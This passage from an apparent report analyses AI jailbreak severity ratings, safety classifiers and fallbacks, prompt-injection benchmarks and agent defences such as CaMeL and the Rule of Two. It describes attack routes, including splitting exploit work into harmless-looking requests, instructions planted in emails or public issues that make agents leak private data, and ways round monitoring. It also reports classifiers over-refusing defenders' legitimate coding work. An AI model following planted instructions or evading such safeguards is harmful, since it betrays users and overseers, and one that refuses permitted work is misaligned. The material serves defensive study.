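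With a capability gain of zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of these other disputes. Reviewers could still consider raising the level if the problem were hard to fix. Moussouris, quoted by Willison, argued that the developer couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. But Anthropic blocked the technique within weeks, though doing so hindered ordinary coding somewhat, so difficulty of fixing is a weak reason for a higher rating.

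### How the rule for combining scores decides the result

Suppose reviewers gave the bypass a capability gain of one instead of zero. They would then have to add the other scores, and an easy, widely known technique scores well on two of those. To see how much difference this makes, imagine that each criterion runs from 0 to 4:

| Imaginary technique | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
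|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and widely known, no gain | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Scoring stops at CJS-0 |
| Easy and widely known, slight gain | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Powerful, but hard to use and little known | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Public universal jailbreak of a very capable model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

One point of capability gain moves the easy technique from the bottom of the scale to a higher total than the powerful one. Under the draft, reviewers who thought this absurd could raise the powerful technique's level but not lower the easy one's.

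One argument for adding the scores is that a slight advantage that thousands of criminals can use may do more harm in total than a large one that only a few experts can use. But if the advantage is slight, most of those criminals could have managed without it. One alternative would be to cap the final level at the capability gain, so that the easy technique could never get more than CJS-1. The current version of CVSS doesn't simply add its measures either. Its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups and asked experts to compare them.

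0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique out of ten. Four points depend on the share of vendors and models it affects, and the other six on the range of subjects and how dangerous the output is. A technique therefore scores higher if it works on more models, whereas on Anthropic's scale, finding that many weaker models can produce the same output lowers the score. 0DIN's score may be useful for deciding how many companies to warn, but it doesn't measure uplift because the formula has no term for what attackers could already do.

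### A universal jailbreak for contrast

Suppose someone publishes a short prompt that gets Fable 5 past all of its cybersecurity safeguards. It works on the first attempt, whether the user wants to find unknown flaws, write exploits or build malware. Fable 5 would then be roughly equivalent to Mythos 5.

Capability gain would score the maximum of 4 if the model speeds up experts in ways that no widely available tool can. This is plausible, given what the earlier Mythos could find. The gap between Anthropic's models has also persisted in later versions, with Anthropic reporting that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. Breadth, ease and discoverability would be high by construction, so the bypass would be rated CJS-4. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic rates a public prompt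 of this kind CJS-4 in its own examples.

Changing one detail can greatly change the rating. If the same prompt worked only on a model no better at hacking than free ones, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would get CJS-0, even though it had removed every safeguard. If it worked on Fable 5 but took months of specialist effort and only a trusted researcher knew it, the capability gain would still be the maximum, but the total would be lower. The developer would have some time to fix the problem before attackers found it.

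For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Reporting a Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 cybersecurity jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers aren't paid, but they may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other companies whose models have the same problem.

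Anthropic's older bounty programme, which requires a non-disclosure agreement, focuses on biological threats. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and grades submissions with an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the Fable 5 programme's openness to outside pressure after the suspension, and would like the same terms for other dangers.

Even with a published scale, the company whose model failed still grades the jailbreak. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a jailbreak too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. They eventually want an outside organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected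 developer, much as the CERT Coordination Center has done for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, but developers can choose whether to respond.

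## Fixing the model and its classifiers

A developer that has confirmed a bypass can usually change its own service faster than anyone can change the software its customers run. It can retrain the model, adjust the classifiers, send risky requests to a weaker model or watch accounts more closely. Most of these measures work against malicious users, and only two, training the model to rank instructions by source and scanning what its tools return, deal directly with planted text.

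| Fix | Against a malicious user | Against planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Only if the planted instruction is obviously harmful |
| Training to rank instructions by source | Little | Yes |
| Classifiers for harmful content | Yes | Only if the instruction asks for blocked content |
| Probes that scan tool results for instructions | No | Yes |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Yes, by limiting what the user can get | No, and it can make matters worse |
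| Data retention and account monitoring | Yes | Partly, by helping to find other victims |

### Training

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them. They mix in harmless requests on the same subjects so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything on those subjects. To teach it to rank instructions, they use examples in which instructions conflict. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to email someone a private file. Developers reward the model for writing the summary and ignoring the instruction in the page.

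Refusal training does little against planted text because many injected instructions, such as forwarding an email, would be fine if the user had given them. Ranking instructions by their source does little against a malicious user, who is entitled to give the model instructions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions it released in September, indicates how well training works without other safeguards. Working as a coding agent, the model refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of legitimate or borderline ones. Anthropic used 61 prompts of each kind and ran each one ten times. A real attacker can also reword the requests that the model refuses. The model was somewhat more willing than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, to accept claims of permission that it couldn't verify. This is worrying because such claims were the usual method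 in the attacks that Cisco Talos studied.

Standing instructions prevent some of the unsafe responses that training doesn't. On a broader set of harmful requests, the model responded safely 94.67% of the time without any, and 99.53% with the ones Anthropic uses on its own website. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Classifiers also improve safety at the expense of refusing more harmless requests, often on a much larger scale.

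### Classifiers and fallback

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard has two stages. First, a probe examines the model's internal activity on every request, which requires little extra computation because the model has already done most of the work. The probe sends anything related to hacking to a separately trained language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained this system on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated attackers, with extra weight on long agent tasks.

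The approach comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written list of what users may and may not get help with. A language model turns the list into thousands of example conversations, and the developer trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

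Anthropic first had 183 people attack a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody found one jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then tested an improved version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got past all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

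The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), introduced the two-stage design and a classifier that judged each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This caught some answers that look innocent on their own. The system used about one fortieth of the computation needed to run the full classifier on everything and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

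Those results are impressive, but they mainly concern chemical and biological weapons, which few honest users ask about in detail. Programmers routinely ask about software flaws, so classifying cybersecurity requests is much harder.

A comparison of three commercial platforms shows how much false alarms can vary. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks set every filter to its strictest level and sent in 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 known jailbreaks. They finished the tests before 10 March 2025, so the scores are out of date.

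| Platform | Jailbreaks that the input filter blocked | Harmless prompts that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 3 stopped just two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, so a strict filter isn't necessarily much safer than a well-built one. Code review was the only kind of harmless request that all three platforms blocked at least once.

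The fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 still gives honest users a response, and it limits attackers to what the weaker model can do. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because the classifiers consistently intervene. But with the fallback switched on, the product behaved slightly worse in Anthropic's alignment tests than the newer model alone, because the older model answered some requests that the newer one would have refused.

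Attackers can also use the fallback notice to learn when they have triggered a classifier. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to limit, without telling users, how much Fable 5 would help them build advanced language models. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer honest users. Any honest users it did catch would have received worse answers without knowing why. Willison recounts that the company apologised after an outcry and made these fallbacks visible.

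### The safety margin, step by step

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and the developer wants to stop every request whose correct score is 70 or more.

1. With a perfect classifier, the developer could block at 70 and leave everyone else alone.
2. Real classifiers make mistakes, and attackers reword their requests to look safer. A request that deserves 80 might get a score of 55 and slip through.
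3. The developer therefore moves the line down to 40. The classifier now stops the request that scored 55.
4. It also stops requests that truly deserve between 40 and 70, most of which are harmless. This band is the safety margin.
5. Some rewordings still work. One of them might lower a request from 60 to 35 and get it past the line, but the user only obtains something that the developer had no strong reason to withhold.

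The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Anthropic's. The company calls the bypass in the last step a minor jailbreak. A narrow or universal jailbreak would unlock requests above 70.

For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four tiers:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and other malware, which offer attackers far more than they offer defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or breaking into systems, which are legitimate only with the right authorisation. This tier includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss.
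- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find too.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches.

Anthropic wants the classifiers to block the first two tiers. The safety margin covers much of the third and, by mistake, some of the fourth.

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the third tier, because weaker models could find the same flaws. The one exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic describes the whole episode as routine defensive work, but its second tier includes exploit development, and the company says it blocks models from generating exploits automatically. Its better argument is that much weaker models produced the same demonstration in retests.

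### The Fable 5 repair

Anthropic says the classifier it trained in response to Amazon's report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, as other blocked requests do.

The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new rewording. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation praised the safeguards from both before and after the repair, but the earlier version had let Amazon's technique through. The praise must therefore refer to the safeguards as a whole, so it is little evidence about this repair.

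Opus 4.8, the weaker model used as the fallback, had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's retests. Someone who repeats Amazon's request could therefore still get a list of flaws from it, unless its own filters block this. The fallback makes sense if the purpose is to withhold only what Fable 5 can do and other models can't, but it would not satisfy an official who wanted to stop people from finding flaws this way at all.

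#### The cost to defenders

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She argues that the organisations that most need help now get a weaker model whenever the classifier flags their requests, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, use open or foreign models that US restrictions don't cover. She also expects other American developers to make their guardrails too sensitive for fear of export controls.

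She compares the situation to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. As a result, browsers and websites used weak encryption, which made data easy to steal. She wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders and raise computing costs.

The argument is convincing for flaws that a free model can find, because blocking Fable 5 doesn't keep those from attackers. It is weaker for difficult flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Moussouris gives no measurement of how much the classifier slowed anyone down. She also quotes Anthropic as saying that an early classifier "refused too many harmless queries", but that classifier was the 2025 prototype, and later versions greatly reduced the problem.

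Anthropic said it knew false alarms would frustrate people, but had accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. It promised to keep refining the classifiers. It had already told reporters in June that it was starting conservatively, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

#### Later changes

The available figures measure how often the safeguards intervened, whether the block was justified or a false alarm. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), put the average at under 5% of sessions. That average includes people who never write code, so programmers probably saw interventions in a larger share of their sessions, and the June repair would have increased that share further.

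The biology safeguards changed first. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. To achieve this, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Professional work in areas such as virology still went to a weaker model.

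With the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

Part of the improvement came from a rule change in Fable 5.1, which lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. This policy would presumably allow the plain request for a security review that Fable 5 refused in Amazon's test. So two months after the repair, Anthropic had decided that much of what Amazon's technique got the model to do wasn't worth blocking.

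Moussouris had good reason to complain, though she didn't get everything she wanted. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does. The company kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same basic arrangement for the November versions, in which the two share an underlying model and the public version has stronger safeguards.

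### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier detects 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False flags: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are false: 9,999 ÷ (9,999 + 99) ≈ 99%

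Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would cut the false flags to about 500, but they would still make up 83% of all flags. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would add only one correct flag.

A developer therefore can't treat a flag as proof of bad intent. Sending 9,999 honest requests to a weaker model is annoying, but banning the people who made them would be indefensible. The number of false flags is also a reason to use two stages. If a second check cleared 99% of the false flags and kept 99% of the correct ones, about 100 false and 98 correct flags would remain, which is few enough for people to read. In practice the second check would do worse, because harmless requests that one classifier wrongly flags are likely to be flagged by another.

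### Repeated attempts and monitoring

An attacker doesn't need a reliable technique if attempts are free. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Monitoring changes this because failed attempts leave evidence. If each failure also carries a 5% chance that the developer notices and permanently closes the account, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%, however many attempts they planned. The attacker can raise that chance by opening new accounts, so monitoring works best when the developer can link accounts to the same person.

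The attempts in real tests are not independent either. According to VentureBeat, the first attempt to inject an instruction into Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 86% after ten. It was 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. This is probably because some test tasks were easy to attack and others almost impossible. An average success rate can therefore overstate the risk that repeated attempts pose to a well-defended task and understate the risk to an easy one.

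The developer has to keep records to find suspicious patterns. Besides the classifiers that act in real time, Anthropic describes running more powerful ones on past conversations to look for jailbreaks. These can take longer over each case and compare many sessions, which helps detect jobs that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days for this purpose, and according to *Behold Mythos!* it does not train models on the data it retains from business customers.

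Companies with confidential code may dislike that arrangement, and in September Anthropic announced that customers would get more control over data and logging. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's safety controls will stay active. But the more data a customer keeps from the developer, the harder it will be to reconstruct an attack.

Monitoring accounts is less useful against planted text. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people, and at a 1% success rate about ten of their agents would follow the instructions in it. The accounts running those agents belong to victims who have done nothing suspicious. Stored records can still help the developer find the same text in other sessions and warn the people affected.

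### Tests with attackers who adapt

A defence can do very well against known attacks and still fail against attacks designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including special prompts, extra training and filters. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each defence and adjusted them according to the results. Using automated search and human attackers, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

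These attackers could keep trying without the risk of losing an account, so the results don't predict how often attacks on a monitored commercial service will succeed. But the results are a strong reason to ignore any claim of robustness that rests only on tests against old attacks. Anthropic cites the study to make a similar point, warning that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

Its own jailbreak tests of Fable 5.1 let attackers adapt. In one, an AI attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model while trying to complete a hacking task. The attacker could tell when it had triggered a block, and could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

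Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got one by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models alone could have done about as well, but it doesn't describe testing this. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

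#### Prompt-injection scores

The launch of Fable 5 led to a dispute about how to read such scores. Anthropic reported that the underlying model had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Results on different tests can support both statements, as the September scores show.

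The Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that people wrote for public competitions and that worked on several models. The other tests below use attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker or professional testers either developed against earlier Claude models or optimised for the test tasks. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
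| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 4.8% | 6.5% | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, original automated attacker | 2.68% | 9.70% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 90.93% | 86.87% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer | 0.18% | 2.50% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.09% | 6.04% | 2.64% | 0% |

The scores in every row but the first are the share of all attempts that succeeded. The extra safeguards are probes that scan tool results for instructions before the model acts on them. For browsing, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

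On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 did much better than models from other companies, the best of which scored 9.2%. But the stronger automated attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts on coding tasks. Gray Swan had trained that attacker on the same 40 tasks used in the test, an advantage few real attackers would have, so the result is more useful as a stress test than as a forecast.

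In the coding tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 occurred after a request had fallen back to Opus 4.8, an older model. The cybersecurity classifier sent about 64% of the requests in the stronger test to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. The classifier, which is meant to guard against malicious users, had routed honest users' work to a model that was easier to hijack. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, had no fallbacks in the original coding test and let through only 0.3% of attacks.

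The size of this effect is uncertain. Gray Swan trained its attacker against earlier Claude models, so the attacks may have suited Opus 4.8 particularly well. On the public benchmark, attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered. Even so, a developer that adds a fallback should test the weaker model for prompt injection too. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

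Scanning tool results reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. But with 200 attempts at each task, the attacker still succeeded at least once on 36 of the 40 tasks. The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent's tools allow it to do.

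## Limiting what the tools can do

A business that runs an agent usually can't retrain the model, but it can decide what the agent may read, run and send. These limits are meant to reduce the harm the model can do if planted text fools it, as is assumed will sometimes happen. Ordinary software can enforce most of them, so an attacker can't get past them by rewording the attack.

### Permissions, sandboxes and network limits

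Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its current task requires. A password or access token often grants more than that. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. An agent that summarises a mailbox only needs to read messages, but its token may also let it send and delete them. The business could instead issue a read-only token that expires when the task ends.

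A hijacked coding agent inside a sandbox could ruin its own copy of a project but not read passwords stored elsewhere on the developer's computer. Sandboxes need testing by people trying to escape them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had each been working in its own sandbox.

Network limits control which outside addresses the agent can contact. The strictest limits block everything except a short list. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that a tool can leak data just by loading an image or offering the user a link. Data can also leak through an approved address if strangers can read what the agent posts there.

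### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick check for the risk of data theft. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text that gets it to collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack.

GitHub's official connector for agents had the whole trifecta. It could read issues that anyone had filed on a public project, read the user's private projects, and open pull requests. In 2025 researchers found that instructions in a public issue could get an agent to copy private material into a pull request. A list of approved addresses would not have prevented this, because the data left through GitHub itself. A token that covered only the public project would have left the agent with nothing private to copy,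 but the user would have lost the convenience of one agent that works across all their projects.

Willison names no victims of this flaw. He lists similar flaws found in more than a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose flaw became known as EchoLeak. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But no vendor can do that for users who combine tools from different suppliers themselves.

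Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the check to other kinds of damage. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that deletes files or installs a package without sending any data out.

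An agent can sometimes switch to a different pair of properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any text an attacker planted on the web is still in the prompt.

Both checks depend on sorting inputs and tools correctly, and Red Hat warns that attackers can find ways to manipulate an input that used to be trustworthy. The checks should be repeated whenever the agent gets a new tool or data source. An agent that passes them can still cause smaller harms, such as repeating a lie from a web page in a summary.

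### An agent that reviews outside code

Suppose an open-source project uses an agent to review pull requests from strangers. The agent reads the proposed code, runs tests and posts comments. It also holds the project's secrets, including a key to a cloud service that some tests use and a token for publishing releases. It therefore has the whole trifecta and breaks the Rule of Two.

| What to remove | How | What the project loses |
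|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Review only code from established maintainers | Review of outside contributions, which was the agent's purpose |
| Secrets | Run the agent without the cloud key, the publishing token or access to private projects | Tests that need the cloud service, and automatic releases, until a maintainer has read the change |
| Communication and changes | Cut off the network, and have a maintainer read and post the agent's draft comments | Immediate feedback to contributors, and automatic labelling and merging |

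The secrets are usually the best thing to remove, because contributors still get a quick review and most tests still run. A separate process can hold the secrets and run the remaining tests after a maintainer has accepted the code. The maintainer needs to read the code first, because malicious code could steal the secrets even without a model.

The agent software still needs credentials to reach the model and post comments. A small program outside the sandbox can hold those credentials and accept only model requests and comment text from the agent. The agent's commands then need no network access.

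The project also has to look for indirect routes to the secrets. Cline's issue-sorting agent did not need the publishing credentials, but it shared a store of temporary files with the release process that used them. Someone who checked only that agent against the trifecta might have approved it. The reviewing agent needs its own store, and the release process should never load files from it.

Even without access to secrets, a hijacked AI reviewer could approve malicious code, so its approval shouldn't count towards those a change needs before merging. Similar protections limited the damage at Datadog.

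### CaMeL

Removing a permission blocks some useful tasks, because they need all three properties. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which tries to keep the permissions and control how information moves between them.

It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison that uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes, text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

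CaMeL fills the gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
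2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. The address came from an untrusted email, so it gets an untrusted label too.
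5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might allow the reminder to go out automatically only if the recipient is already on a trusted list. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The email may fool the quarantined model, but the model can only fill in an address, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection in a similar way. If the planted text supplies a false address instead, the rule in the last step should catch it.

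*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs. If the plan is to pay urgent invoices today and the rest next week, an attacker can try to make an invoice look urgent. The user or their employer also has to write sensible rules and keep them up to date.

A business can adopt part of the idea without building an interpreter. Red Hat describes systems in which the agent that reads untrusted text can pass only restricted types of data, and no free text, to the agent with the tools. A date or a choice from a fixed list leaves little room for an instruction. But the agent with the tools may fail at tasks that require the missing context.

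#### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) is the standard test for such defences. It has 97 realistic tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel) and 629 security cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. Testers measure how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Reruns in three 2026 papers, *SecureClaw*, *Kairos* and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands), support the claim about attacks but not the one about task performance. All the CaMeL figures below are for CaMeL with its rules switched on or for its released version as adapted for the test.

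| Rerun | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL, without attacks | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all settings | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| *Kairos*, all settings, one of its agent models | 0.4% | 40.4% | 87.0% with no defence |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only, GPT-5.2 | None | 37.5% | 66.7% with CaMeL's rules off |

Each rerun was done by people presenting a competing system, who may not have set CaMeL up as well as its designers would have. But the three reruns agree closely enough that the loss is probably real. Much of it seems to come from the rules, since GPT-5.2 completed far more of the banking tasks without them. A real user might have approved some of the blocked actions.

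Planning in advance is another cause. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules and found that most failures happened because the model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already provides for that case. Better models make better plans. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

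AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming too weak to distinguish good defences from bad ones. In a version for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence, and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote the planted text in response to each defence's behaviour. A filter that had blocked every original attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini then let through 28% of the rewritten ones. Defences that restrict the agent's actions generally held up better. Attacks worked best when the user had left the action open, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever a message said. A plan based only on the user's request is of little use in such cases, because the request doesn't specify the action.

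Usefulness scores can also make a defence look better than it is. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more open-ended tasks, and all the defended GPT-4o agents in its comparison completed far fewer of them than the undefended agent did.

#### Successors in 2026

Several newer systems try to recover the lost usefulness or extend the protection:

- RANDORI, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, practises on artificial data until its program works and only then touches the real accounts. The planner can also declare in advance that it will trust a particular untrusted value, such as a friend's bank details on a web page. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. It implements only some of CaMeL's rules, though, and a planner that trusts too many values would reopen the gap.
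- Multi-CaMeL, from Peters-Gill and colleagues, protects teams of agents. One CaMeL agent can copy untrusted text into a message to another, which then treats the text as its user's request. The new system sends instructions and data separately. It reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL to zero.
- CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, checks the whole program before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and tell the planner what is missing.
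- *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The basic version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and an extra check on what the screen showed raised this to 6.6 times. An attack that altered the pixels of an image still fooled the check.

*Kairos* and *SecureClaw* let agents complete more tasks at a slightly higher risk. In the Kairos test above, 1.3% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, and it completed 84.6% of the tasks, nearly as many as the undefended agent. A company whose agent can move large sums of money might still prefer CaMeL.

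CaMeL's guarantee also depends on correct software. Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter sometimes fails to label a value that depends on untrusted data. They also found that when a program fails and the planner tries again, the error can carry information from the untrusted data back to the planner. Engineers can fix such flaws only after someone finds them.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

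CaMeL and the Rule of Two both fall back on asking a person, which works only if the person reads the question. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge user fatigue, in which people constantly asked for permission start agreeing to everything. Willison adds that this can happen to experts, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 results from an attack. The user will see an attack about once every 50 days, after approving thousands of harmless actions, and few people would still be reading the requests carefully by then.

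It helps to ask users for approval less often, and only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. Rules like CaMeL's can approve safe cases automatically. Each request should show the recipient and content directly from the tool call, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary. Products are already moving away from constant questions. Willison noted that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which interrupts users less, the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans.

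### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that targets the communication part of the trifecta. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it for enterprise customers in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, users who turn it on get only stored copies of web pages and lose agent mode and deep research, which carry out long tasks.

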